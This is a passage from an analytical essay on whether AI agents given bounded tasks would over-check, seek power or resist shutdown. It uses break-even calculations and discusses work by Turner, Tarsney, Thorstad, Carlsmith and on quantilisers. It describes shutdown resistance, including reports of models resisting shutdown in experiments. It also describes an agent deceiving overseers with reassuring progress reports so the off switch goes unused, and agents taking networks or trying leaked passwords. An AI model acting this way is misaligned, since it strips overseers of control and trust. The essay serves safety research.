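If checks carry no penalty, the AI never stops, because each one is a gain. If each check carries a penalty of 0.00001, the AI stops after three, because the fourth would gain less than that. If the penalty is a thousand times smaller, at 0.00000001, it stops after six. In general, check number *n* gains 0.09 × 10⁻ⁿ, so each tenfold cut in the penalty adds just one check. With weaker checks that catch only half of the remaining mistakes, the AI would make nine at the higher penalty and 19 at the lower.

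The AI therefore keeps checking endlessly only if more effort has no downside for it, or almost none. This is a serious weakness in the argument as people often tell it. The AI in the example has the same goal and permanent doubt as Bostrom's, but it stops after a handful of checks.

But the cost restrains the AI only if the AI counts it. The factory pays the electricity bill, and a large bill matters to an AI that values only paperclips only when the factory can no longer afford the next check. The same is true of harm. Suppose each check ties up a hospital's computers for a minute, and the AI counts only its own effort, at 0.00001 a check. It still checks three times. If it also counted the hospital's loss, at 0.001 a check, it would stop after one, because the second check gains only 0.0009.

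Penalizing an AI for the effort it uses is a poor substitute for making it care about harm. The penalty could even make harm more likely, since taking over someone else's computers may take less effort than setting up new ones.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to examine how a superintelligent agent with unknown desires would behave. He disputes the common assumption that effort would cost such an agent very little. A cost, he argues, is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims that costs are low for a superintelligence is making an assumption about its desires. People who worry about superintelligence usually hold that intelligence is compatible with almost any desires, and if that is true, they aren't entitled to this assumption.

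Gallow is right about actions an agent avoids because it dislikes them. An AI that strongly preferred to leave other people's computers alone wouldn't lose that preference by becoming more capable. But an agent may also avoid an action because its time and resources are limited. Time spent checking can't be spent on something else, and a faster agent with more computers gives up less by checking.

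Lowering the cost of each check doesn't necessarily increase the resources used for checking. In the example, cutting that cost a thousandfold doubles the number of checks from three to six, but the total cost falls from 0.00003 to 0.00000006. An AI that became more efficient and still counted every unit of electricity would check more and consume less. The danger comes from an AI that gives little or no weight to the resources it consumes.

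The example also assumes that each check catches mistakes the previous ones missed. Recounting the paperclips with the same faulty camera would probably repeat the same error. To reduce its doubt further, the AI might need a second camera, then an independent computer, and eventually access to systems outside the factory. If it counted the effort of checking as a drawback, it would probably stop at some point. If it didn't, its checks could extend further and further beyond the factory, even though the order was still for a million paperclips.

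A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests limiting the energy an AI can use, counting all activity under its control. A firm cap would eventually end the checking. But the AI would still have no reason to save energy below the cap, and someone would have to define which activities it controls.

### Open-ended parts inside a bounded system

Even when an AI's overall goal is bounded, a part of it can work without limit, like the memory routine mentioned earlier. Suppose a developer's agent has until noon to fix a bug and traces it to a slow database. It tells a helper agent to make the database as fast as possible. By noon the bug is gone and the main agent has finished, but the helper might go on reorganising records and requesting more servers all afternoon, because the database could always be faster. The main agent could shut the helper down, but it has no reason to if its goal covers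 only the bug.

Most components that minimise or maximise something are harmless. A file-compression program looks for the smallest possible file, but it chooses only among ways of encoding the data, so it won't acquire a server however long it runs. Soares is concerned about components that themselves have a wide choice of actions and some ability to plan. He says that if developers don't understand a system well enough to know whether it contains such components, the safety of its main goal may not matter.

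A developer can read the written instructions one agent gives another, add a stopping point and set the helper's permissions to expire at a set time. It is much harder to tell whether something like an open-ended search has developed inside a neural network, because nobody wrote the network's parts separately.

### What does a deadline limit?

Gallow gives an example in which a simple goal seems to rule out excessive effort. An imaginary superintelligence, Sia, wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gallow argues that Sia would be irrational to improve its own intelligence, hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because each would delay the milk.

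His argument is convincing for the time before the milk arrives, but it may not cover what happens afterwards. Sia would fetch the milk first, but the carton might contain cream. Since a late quart is better than none, checking the milk and replacing it if necessary would still have some value. "As soon as possible" favors early delivery but sets no time after which delivery is worthless, so if extra effort has no downside, Sia could keep checking forever.

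According to the same reply, a fixed deadline avoids the problem. If Sia's goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, after ten minutes it has either succeeded or failed. Nothing it discovers later can change the outcome, so it gains nothing by checking again.

This is right if Sia values the delivery itself. If training had instead taught it to value being confident that it had delivered the milk, it could still gain by checking afterwards. Even with the correct goal, Sia can't be completely certain that the ten minutes are over (an instance of Cromwell's rule). If it counted nothing against further effort, it would therefore have a very small reason to continue. Almost any drawback it did count would soon outweigh that reason.

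A fixed deadline can end an AI's work, but it doesn't limit how hard the AI works before then. Arbital's broom has a deadline of 1pm, but it can flood the workshop well before that. A short deadline may also lead to more reckless methods, since careful ones take too long. With ten minutes to deliver the milk, Sia might drive through red lights.

A deadline also doesn't limit effects that appear later. Arbital notes that nothing in the broom's goal forbids it to destroy the world after 1pm. The goal gives it no reason to do so either, because every action after 1pm scores the same. Damage that the broom sets in motion before 1pm seems a more realistic danger. If it opens a water main at 12:50 to make sure the cauldron is full, and the street floods at 1:30, the flood has no effect on its choice. A flood at 12:55 wouldn't affect its choice either, because its goal covers only the cauldron.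 But if the apprentice had also told it to keep the street dry until 1pm, it would have a reason to avoid the earlier flood but not the later one.

Deadlines make some elaborate plans pointless. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons, and goals that take little effort to achieve, should make an AI less inclined to invest in infrastructure or greater intelligence rather than work directly on the problem. An AI asked to deliver milk in ten minutes, for example, has no time to build a chip factory first. A noon deadline probably rules out most large projects for an AI that works at human speed, but a much faster AI could do more before noon, so the same deadline would protect people less. Training an AI to disregard everything beyond a short horizon is a separate problem, and a harder one than writing a deadline into its goal.

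The reply to Gallow also claims that repeated tasks can be safe. Suppose an AI must make exactly ten million paperclips every year. It could take over the planet to recount this year's batch, but that might set off a geological disaster, or people might fight back and win, and either would threaten next year's production. After thousands of recounts, even these remote risks would be greater than the remaining chance of a miscount, so the AI would not take over the planet.

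This works the same way as the downside of a check, because the AI counts the loss of next year's paperclips. But it is a weaker safeguard than a fixed deadline. The AI has less reason to fear human resistance as it becomes more powerful, and a yearly quota never ends, so it isn't a task by Arbital's definition. An AI with such a quota would have a reason to care about its own situation next year and every year after.

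### Would a trained model behave like the broom?

The main objection to this is that the broom maximises a single goal, and nobody builds language models that way. Developers adjust a model until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing a utility function into it. The model may end up with a set of habits, such as running the tests, reporting the result and stopping.

Whether an AI would pour another bucket into the cauldron depends on what it maximises, and on whether it pursues an outcome in the world at all. Calling it an expected utility maximiser doesn't settle either question. The traditional argument is that any sufficiently rational agent must behave like a maximiser, because others could exploit it if its choices were inconsistent. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* explains why this establishes much less than it seems to. A robot that does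 nothing but twitch also counts as a maximiser, because someone can write a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which it twitches and 0 to all others. So does an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A". Neither would try to fill a cauldron, let alone flood a workshop.

Several commenters on *Superintelligence 12* object that capable minds don't work like the broom. One cites Herbert Simon's observation that people usually accept an answer that is good enough and move on to the next problem. People also have many aims, including food, warmth and helping their friends, and they don't try to combine them into one score before every decision. Another commenter replies that human minds are the messy product of natural selection, and someone who built a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function. Developers don't make current models that way,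 though it may be possible. They also have a commercial reason to avoid it because, as a further commenter puts it, no one would pay the electricity bill for a maximiser that never stopped optimising.

Having several aims doesn't by itself make an AI stop, though. A broom that wanted a full cauldron, a swept floor and a lit fire could doubt whether it had achieved each one. If it were short of time, it would have to divide its effort among them, but with enough time and helpers it could check everything. Wanting a swept floor would give it a reason not to flood the workshop, but it would still have no reason to avoid taking water from the neighbour's well.

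The point about doubt also holds despite the objection. No agent can be certain that it has finished a job in the world, so something else has to make it stop. A person might stop out of boredom or hunger. A trained model might stop because of a habit of finishing once the tests pass, a learned reluctance to waste computing time, or a threshold for "good enough", which has difficulties of its own. Training or design has to supply these, because a small task doesn't do so automatically. A model that developers reward heavily for passing tests and never penalise for extra effort is plausibly more likely to keep working, as the broom does, than a model trained on a strict budget.

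The objection is much more damaging to the step from excessive checking to catastrophe. That step requires an AI that sees almost no downside to extra effort, gives little weight to anything outside its task, and can act on a huge scale. Trained models needn't meet the first two conditions, and Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. A developer's agent could still waste a morning on needless tests, or borrow forty computers, without coming close to causing a catastrophe.

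## When would an AI with a small task gain by seeking power or avoiding shutdown?

An agent that wastes a morning on needless tests is a nuisance, but it would be dangerous if it also had a reason to take control of things other people need or to stop them from switching it off. According to a well-known argument, almost any goal gives an agent some reason to do both. For a small task that reason is usually very weak, but a few ordinary circumstances can make it strong.

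### Why an errand is enough

Stephen Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot that only plays chess. He wrote that without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do these things. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes the passage and adds that the field's standard textbook still uses the example. If a chess machine blackmailed its opponent or hijacked extra computers, its behavior would follow from having winning as its sole objective.

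Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in 2012. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as things that would help with a wide range of final goals. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that most of these goals amount to having more power. A dead robot can't affect anything, and money and information let an agent do more of whatever it wants.

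The argument that an AI could gain by seeking power or avoiding shutdown doesn't depend on ambitious goals. Its examples include fetching coffee and winning one game of chess, which are both bounded tasks. Clark gives the simplest reason, which is that if a goal takes any time, shutting the agent down before it has finished makes success less likely. An agent told to fix a bug by noon can't do it if someone switches it off at ten.

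An agent asked to fix a bug by noon has little reason to avoid shutdown once noon has passed and the bug is fixed. It would lose only the chance to check its work if it still had a slight doubt. An agent that wants as much profit as possible loses something whenever it is shut down.

An agent can also have a reason to seek power or avoid shutdown without doing either. A driver who is late for a meeting has a reason to run red lights but usually stops at them. To predict what an agent with a small task would do, we have to compare what it could gain with what it would risk.

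### The break-even point

Suppose an agent can either do its task by ordinary means or first try to seize power, for example by taking over the company's network. Let *s* be the chance that it finishes by ordinary means, *t* the chance that it finishes once it holds power, and *p* the chance that the seizure succeeds. Assume that a failed seizure is worth nothing to the agent, because someone notices and shuts it down. Seizing power then has an expected utility of *p* × *t*, so it pays only if

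*p* × *t* > *s*, which means *p* > *s*/*t*.

All the numbers in this elementary illustration are invented, and it is not a published result. For the open-ended goal, *s* and *t* are shares of the best achievable outcome, because such a goal is never completed.

| Goal | *s* | *t* | Power pays if *p* exceeds | Gain if *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an ordinary bug by noon | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.9901 | 0.009 |
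| Make the company as profitable as possible | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.989 |
| Solve a very hard problem by a set date | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.849 |
| Fix the bug although someone plans to shut the agent down at ten | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.202 | 0.789 |

An agent fixing an ordinary bug would gain by seizing power only if the seizure were nearly certain to succeed. If it already has a 99% chance of fixing the bug, it would be foolish to risk that on a plan that works 90% of the time. For the profit-seeking agent, even a seizure with a 2% chance of success is worth trying.

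If the seizure is almost sure to work, at *p* = 0.999, even the bug-fixing agent gains by seizing power, but only by about 0.009. A small aversion would therefore be enough to stop it. It would leave the network alone if it minded taking over about as much as losing one percentage point off its chance of fixing the bug. The profit-seeking agent would need an aversion of about 0.989, nearly as strong as its desire for the best outcome it could achieve.

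No plan can raise the chance of success above 1, so the agent can gain at most 1 − *s* from anything it does. An agent that is very likely to succeed anyway has very little to gain from any plan, including world domination. I think this is the best argument for the safety of small tasks, but it depends directly on how likely the task is to succeed and only indirectly on the task's size.

The third row shows that a bounded task can still give an AI reason to seek power if the task is hard. Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions the story as an early form of the worry. The task is bounded, because an agent that has found a proof can stop. But if its chance of finding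 one by ordinary means is 5%, its calculation looks much more like the profit-seeker's than the bug-fixer's. The bounded tasks people would most like to give a very capable AI, such as curing cancer, are mostly difficult in this way.

The fourth row is about shutdown. If the agent lets someone switch it off at ten, a colleague might still fix the bug, but the chance that it is gone by noon falls to 20%. The agent then gains by blocking the shutdown if the attempt has more than a 20.2% chance of success. So an agent with an easy task has little reason to seek power but can still have considerable reason to resist being shut down.

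### Which chance rises faster?

A more capable agent would be better at seizing a network, which raises *p*, but it would also be better at fixing bugs, which raises *s*. Suppose there are three versions of the agent, each more capable than the last. The first has *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.99, so trying to seize the network helps only if *p* exceeds 0.909, and its actual *p* is 0.01. The second has *s* = 0.99 and *t* = 0.9999, so it needs a *p* above 0.9901, but its *p* is 0.5. The third has a *p* of 0.999, but if *s* has risen to 0.9999 and *t* to 0.99999, it needs a *p* above 0.99991 and still does better by just fixing the bug.

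If *p* also climbed to 0.99999, power would pay after all, with a gain of about 0.00008. Almost any scruple would outweigh that.

The outcome is worse where *s* stops rising as the agent improves. Suppose the repair needs approval from a manager who refuses one request in a hundred. Greater programming skill won't raise *s* above 0.99, but control of the approval system would. As agents improve, the tasks where they still gain by seeking power should increasingly be ones where success depends on other people's decisions rather than the agent's skill, and these are also the cases where people least want to be overruled.

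The assumption that a failed attempt is worth nothing is also questionable. It fits a dramatic seizure of power that gets the agent shut down, but not a petty one. If an agent tries a password it found in a configuration file and the password doesn't work, it can go back to fixing the bug, perhaps with a 98% chance of success instead of 99%. With a failed attempt worth 0.98, the agent gains by seeking power once *p* exceeds about 0.5. The more easily an agent can recover from a failed attempt, the lower the chance of success it needs to make trying worthwhile, so agents with small tasks would probably overstep in small ways well before they did so in large ones.

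### Most reward functions favour staying on

Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of part of the traditional argument. They work with Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical worlds with a fixed list of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and that action, sometimes together with chance, determines the next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They define a state's power as roughly how much reward an optimal agent starting there would collect, averaged over many reward functions.

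A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can shut down and stay in the state "off" for ever, or it can keep running and settle in any one of four other states. If five different rewards are shuffled over the five states in every possible way, "off" gets the highest reward in a fifth of the shuffles. In the rest, an agent that cares about the long run does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffles favour the larger set of final states as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

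How strongly this applies depends on the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one, and at 0.99 it counts for about 90%. An agent with a rate of 0 considers only the next state, so if rewards are random it is as likely to step towards few options as towards many. One result from Turner and colleagues holds at every rate, but it requires a symmetry between the routes that real environments seldom have. Their result about shutdown applies to agents at the upper end of the scale, which maximise average reward over an unlimited future.

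An event that happens only once doesn't matter to such an agent, because its effect vanishes in the average. The shutdown result therefore applies to a goal that gives reward for every moment the bug stays fixed, but not to one that gives reward once, at noon. The two goals look alike in an instruction, and training could easily instil the ongoing goal when the developer intended the one-time goal.

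The theorem has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world, that the number of states is finite, and that the agent's policy is optimal, which learned policies rarely are. The paper conjectures that agents with discount rates close to 1 would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but states that its results don't prove superintelligent AI will seek power.

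Even in the model, an action that leads to less power can be the better choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the action that leads to less power is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. Taking over a company's network would presumably also be a detour for an AI asked to change one line of code.

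Thorstad raises the more basic objection that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would prefer robbery. If blackmail and murder were added to the options, most of the shuffles would favour a crime. This doesn't make him likely to commit one, because nothing in his upbringing came close to giving him the shuffled values.

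He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions would now favour Dreamland, so the danger would be implausibly easy to fix. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But then the number of states never mattered, and "off" is no longer at a disadvantage for being only one state.

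I find this objection convincing against reading the theorem as a forecast. But if we knew nothing about an agent's rewards, we should still expect them to favour staying on. Turner and colleagues note that designers know something about the rewards because they try to specify good ones. How much the theorem should worry us about a bug-fixing agent therefore depends on how much we know about its goal from its training.

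### Can we rank an agent's options by power?

Tarsney's agents face a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a final outcome, and they maximise expected utility over those outcomes instead of rewards that accumulate over time. This setup suits a task that succeeds or fails once. He draws utility functions at random, assuming only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

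On this approach, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Tarsney defines "wider" in several ways, and whether an agent would seek power depends on which one we choose. Suppose position A lets the agent do everything it could do from position B and more. A random agent is then more likely to choose A than B, but the extra options may be of no use to it. If A lets the agent make whatever it wants more likely than it could from B, practically every agent chooses A. Having enough money or computing power might come close to being in such a position.

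Survival fits the weaker version. With some idealisation, an agent that is still running could get whatever would have happened after its shutdown by doing nothing, so staying on never removes an option. Free information doesn't remove options either, because an agent can always ignore it. An agent fixing a bug would therefore have some reason to read files it doesn't strictly need.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. His example works with any number of outcomes. With ten, the first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it triple the weight of any one outcome, giving that outcome a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12.

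An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It prefers the first option, which rules out the bad outcome and so scores 1, while the second scores 11/12. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0. It prefers the second option, which scores 1/4, while the first scores 1/9. Neither option is therefore more powerful in a sense that suits both agents.

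An agent with an easy bounded task seems easy to satisfy. If the task is to write a program, most of the futures open to the agent contain a working one, and it gains mainly from guarding against the few that don't. It might run another test or keep a backup, just as an agent filling a cauldron might add a second camera to check the level. These precautions give it only a little power. A profit-maximiser is hard to satisfy because a better outcome is always possible, so it has reason to seek the power to reach extreme outcomes. An AI looking for a proof that nobody has found is also hard to satisfy, even though its task is bounded.

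The ranking problem shrinks when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser can do better than that, whatever its goal. No agent will have absolute power in practice, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so instrumental convergence is more informative about an agent that could plausibly gain it. Instrumental convergence may not be very informative where many strong agents keep one another in check and trying to seize power is risky.

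He allows two exceptions even where near-absolute power is within reach: the agent's prospects may already be very good without it, or seeking it may have serious drawbacks for the agent. The same two factors decide the break-even calculation. An agent with an easy task already has good prospects, since *s* is close to 1. Good security and a trained reluctance to overstep can create serious drawbacks to seeking power. A hard task provides neither condition, and a planned shutdown removes the good prospects of an agent that had them.

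Tarsney notes that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. When the stakes are as small as they are in the bug fix, a slight attraction matters as much as a slight aversion. At *p* = 0.98, trying to take the network leaves the agent only about 0.01 worse off, so a slight liking for control would be enough to make it try. Which way a model leans depends on its training, and we can't work that out from theory.

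Power in Tarsney's sense also needn't come at anyone's expense. He describes a group ordering pizza in which everyone is so deferential that any one of them could have whatever toppings they liked by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Similarly, an agent that wants more computers can often ask for them, and conflict arises when people refuse.

### Useful for a goal, and actually pursued

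Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one. The first is that certain things, such as survival or resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The third is that these agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He thinks the first claim is much easier to establish than the second, and the second much easier than the third.

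He uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he very much hopes to receive his salary each month, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and this isn't only because they expect to fail.

The break-even numbers partly support this. The first claim is true of the bug-fixing agent whenever *t* is greater than *s*, which is nearly always the case. The second also requires a high *p* and not too much aversion. The third is true only if the agent cares more about a gain of less than one percentage point than about everything it would destroy. If it gives any noticeable weight to the welfare of the people around it, a gain of 0.009 is far too small to outweigh the harm to them.

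Gallow reaches a weaker form of convergence by asking what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He finds mild biases where others had claimed near-certainties. Such an agent leans towards keeping its desires as they are and towards choices that leave it more choices later, but he thinks we should give no better than even odds that it will act to promote its own survival. Tarsney's result favours survival more because he assumes that a surviving agent can always reproduce the consequences of its own shutdown by doing nothing.

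I think Clark has the best reply to Gallow. He argues that random desires are irrelevant if we already know the agent has a job to do. If the job takes until noon, it is less likely to succeed if the agent stops at ten, and we can show this without assuming anything about the distribution of goals. He concedes that this gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do. That is a large concession, because the agent's behavior on small tasks depends almost entirely on the size of the incentive.

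Thorstad asks for reasons to think that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power. Another reply, from Tarsney, is that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. I agree, but this doesn't rescue the argument that an AI would seek power when given a bounded task. Someone making that argument has to show that the first superintelligent agent would seek power in order to fix a bug, and a 50% chance of that looks far too high unless training has given the agent some other goal.

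An AI with a small task has a stronger incentive to avoid shutdown than to seek power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. According to the theorem, under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what will happen if it keeps running will prevent anyone from pressing its off button, and an agent that prefers what will happen if it is shut down will press the button itself. An agent halfway through a bug fix seems to belong to the first group.

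Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to carry on with its task, but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to. The request also gives the agent evidence that it is about to break something, particularly if a developer urgently tells it to halt. In the break-even calculation, the agent should then lower its estimate of *t*, because the developer may have noticed that the repair is deleting the customer records.

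This works only if the agent either cares what people want or accepts that it might be wrong about its goal. Clark argues that an agent which treats its goal and its own competence as settled learns nothing from an attempt to override it, so it sees the off switch only as a risk. He adds that the agent could reduce this risk without hurting anybody. It could keep everyone healthy and content while arranging matters so that the few people who hold the switch never feel moved to use it. A bug-fixing agent, for example, might send reassuring progress reports until noon. Clark admits that people disagree about how common such agents are, and his paper is a single-author preprint.

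In some experiments, models have resisted shutdown to finish ordinary tasks, and some researchers are trying to build agents with no preference about how long they run. Researchers would have little reason to study either if small tasks completely removed the incentive to avoid shutdown.

### What would a capability threshold consist of?

Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about power-seeking AI, sets out conditions that suggest that whether an AI with a small task would turn dangerous depends on more than its intelligence. He divides them into agency, motivation and incentives.

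Agency is the ability to make plans and act on them. The agent has to compare plans, let the comparison determine its behaviour, and stick to the chosen plan long enough to carry it out. It also has to think of seizing power as an option, which a weak agent may not do because it doesn't know how it could use the company's network. Carlsmith thinks current agents already meet many of these conditions and that developers are working towards the rest, because a good assistant needs most of the same abilities. Keeping the task bounded doesn't much reduce the agency an AI needs, because fixing a difficult bug also takes planning and persistence.

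A deadline can weaken an agent's motivation to seek power, because the agent must care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough to win power and then use it. In Carlsmith's example, an agent has ten minutes to finish a coding task. More computing power might help in principle, but the agent may not have time to hack into anything. He thinks many of the tasks people want done are so short that even highly competent agents would be unlikely to gain from large-scale power-seeking, with exceptions such as growing a company over five years. But like the noon deadline, a short time limit protects people less as agents get faster.

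Carlsmith thinks incentives are the part people most often neglect. An agent compares its best way of going rogue with its best non-rogue option. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would have to spend the rest of her life on the run. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present job, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid prison. For an AI, these correspond in order to *s*, *t*, its aversion, and the value it gives to failure, which the simple formula set at zero.

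An AI therefore crosses the threshold on a given task when it can find and carry out a plan for taking power, has time to use that power before the task ends, and expects the gain to outweigh its scruples and the risk of failure. Greater ability moves it towards the threshold by improving its plans, shortening the time it needs and raising *p*, but moves it away by raising *s*. No intelligence test score could mark the threshold, because the same model could be well short of it when fixing an ordinary bug and past it when given an unsolved problem and a month to work on it.

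People can also move the threshold without changing the model. Better security lowers *p*. Giving the agent legitimate access to what it needs raises *s*. This is easy to do, and I suspect it gets too little attention. A leaked password raises *p*, as does running many copies that can work together.

The calculation becomes simpler and more worrying when the AI is extremely capable. Much of the older literature assumes a superintelligence with what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a version that could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI need not fear failure, and its scruples may not restrain it much either, because it can look for a route that doesn't violate them. An agent averse to hacking, for instance, might persuade an administrator to hand over the password. The only remaining restraint is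 *s*, so any slight advantage in having taken over would be enough to favor takeover.

Even then, the aversion in the bug-fix example needs to be worth only about 0.01. But the AI has to be averse to taking control by any route, not just by the methods that people thought to train against. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the first superintelligence would have this kind of advantage if progress were very fast. He also thinks it far from certain, because people could use the slightly weaker AIs that already existed to guard against it. He is less optimistic about avoiding a situation in which several powerful AIs could take control if they all chose to, whether together or separately.

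## Can an AI be made to settle for good enough?

An agent that gains from every increase in its chance of success always has a reason to keep working. The obvious remedy is to set a chance of success at which it can stop.

### Setting a threshold

Arbital gives the enchanted broom a threshold of this kind. The broom accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. Suppose eight buckets give a 96% chance and nine give 97%. A maximiser would pour the ninth, but a satisficer would accept either plan. It treats all plans that meet the threshold as equally good, so it has no reason to pursue ever more laborious plans for slightly better odds.

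But flooding the workshop also passes, just as taking the forty computers did for the bug fix. Which acceptable plan the agent chooses may depend on the order in which it considers them. If it considers familiar plans first, it will probably pour eight buckets and stop, but if it starts with the plans that are quickest to carry out, it might open a water main.

The threshold also has to suit the difficulty of the task. Ordinary methods fix an ordinary bug 99% of the time, so they easily pass a threshold of 95%. But suppose the task is an unsolved problem that ordinary work would solve 5% of the time, and taking over a data centre would raise the chance to 96%. The takeover would then be the only plan the satisficer could accept. Lowering the threshold to 5% would let ordinary work pass, but the agent would then accept a plan expected to fail 19 times in 20.

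Stuart Armstrong described another loophole in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility, so giving it a job scores at least as well as leaving the job to a satisficer. If a satisficer has an acceptable plan, then handing the job to a maximiser is also acceptable. This may be easier than carrying out the plan if the plan is complicated and the satisficer can readily rewrite its own code.

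The title claims more than this argument shows. One commenter points out that a satisficer with an acceptable plan has no reason to prefer becoming a maximiser. Another constructed a case in which a satisficer does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected nine paperclips. On a game show she tosses a coin and gets eight if she loses. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would take the nine and average 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and average nine. She could avoid the rewrite by judging whole strategies instead of single moves, but in this game she would then behave like a maximiser anyway.

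A more ordinary risk is that the satisficer starts an open-ended helper, like the one told to make the database as fast as possible. If doing so gives a 95% chance of fixing the bug, the threshold doesn't rule it out.

Rewording the threshold causes other problems. A plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips makes ten on average, so it passes a threshold of nine expected paperclips even though it almost certainly produces none. Counting at most nine paperclips in any outcome rules out that gamble, but an agent that maximises the capped count still has a reason to keep checking, because each check can slightly raise the probability that it has made nine. Another proposal requires that expected utility never fall below the threshold again once the agent reaches it. A reply under Armstrong's post points out that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as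 it reached the threshold, so that it never received evidence that would lower its expected utility.

### The quantiliser

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions. For a bug fix, it would work like this:

1. Take a trusted distribution *P*, which gives each possible action a probability. *P* might be how likely a competent programmer is to choose each repair.
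2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability, such as the best 1%.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under *P*.

With *q* = 1, the agent imitates programmers. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to things programmers might do. For values in between, it behaves like a programmer performing unusually well.

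The rule comes with a guarantee. Let *Q*(*a*) be the probability that the quantiliser takes action *a*. Actions outside the top fraction get a probability of zero. The ones inside originally added up to *q*, so the agent divides each by *q* to make them add up to 1. No action's probability can therefore grow by more than a factor of 1/*q*:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *P*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be any harm the action causes that the score leaves out, where *c*(*a*) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

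Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *P*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows what *c* is. If programmers rarely delete customer records to fix a bug, a quantiliser modelled on their behaviour with *q* = 0.01 will do so at most a hundred times as often, even if its designers never considered that risk.

If the designers require the inequality to hold for every possible harm, a quantiliser is also the best possible agent. For any action, there is a possible harm that only that action causes, so the inequality limits each action's probability to 1/*q* times its probability under *P*. An agent within that limit gets the highest expected score by giving each action its maximum probability, from the top-ranked down, until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantiliser does.

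This partly closes Armstrong's loophole. Building a maximiser is often a good way to pass a threshold, but MIRI argues that a quantiliser will avoid building one if that action is very rare in the trusted distribution. In 2015, it was safe to assume that programmers rarely did such things. Programmers now hand work to AI agents all the time, so starting a powerful agent would be normal in a distribution copied from their current habits.

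### How much does the guarantee cover?

As an illustration that isn't from Taylor's paper, suppose one action in a million under the trusted distribution is ruinous.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Limit on the chance of a ruinous action |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 1 |
| 0.000000001 | 1,000, which is no limit at all |

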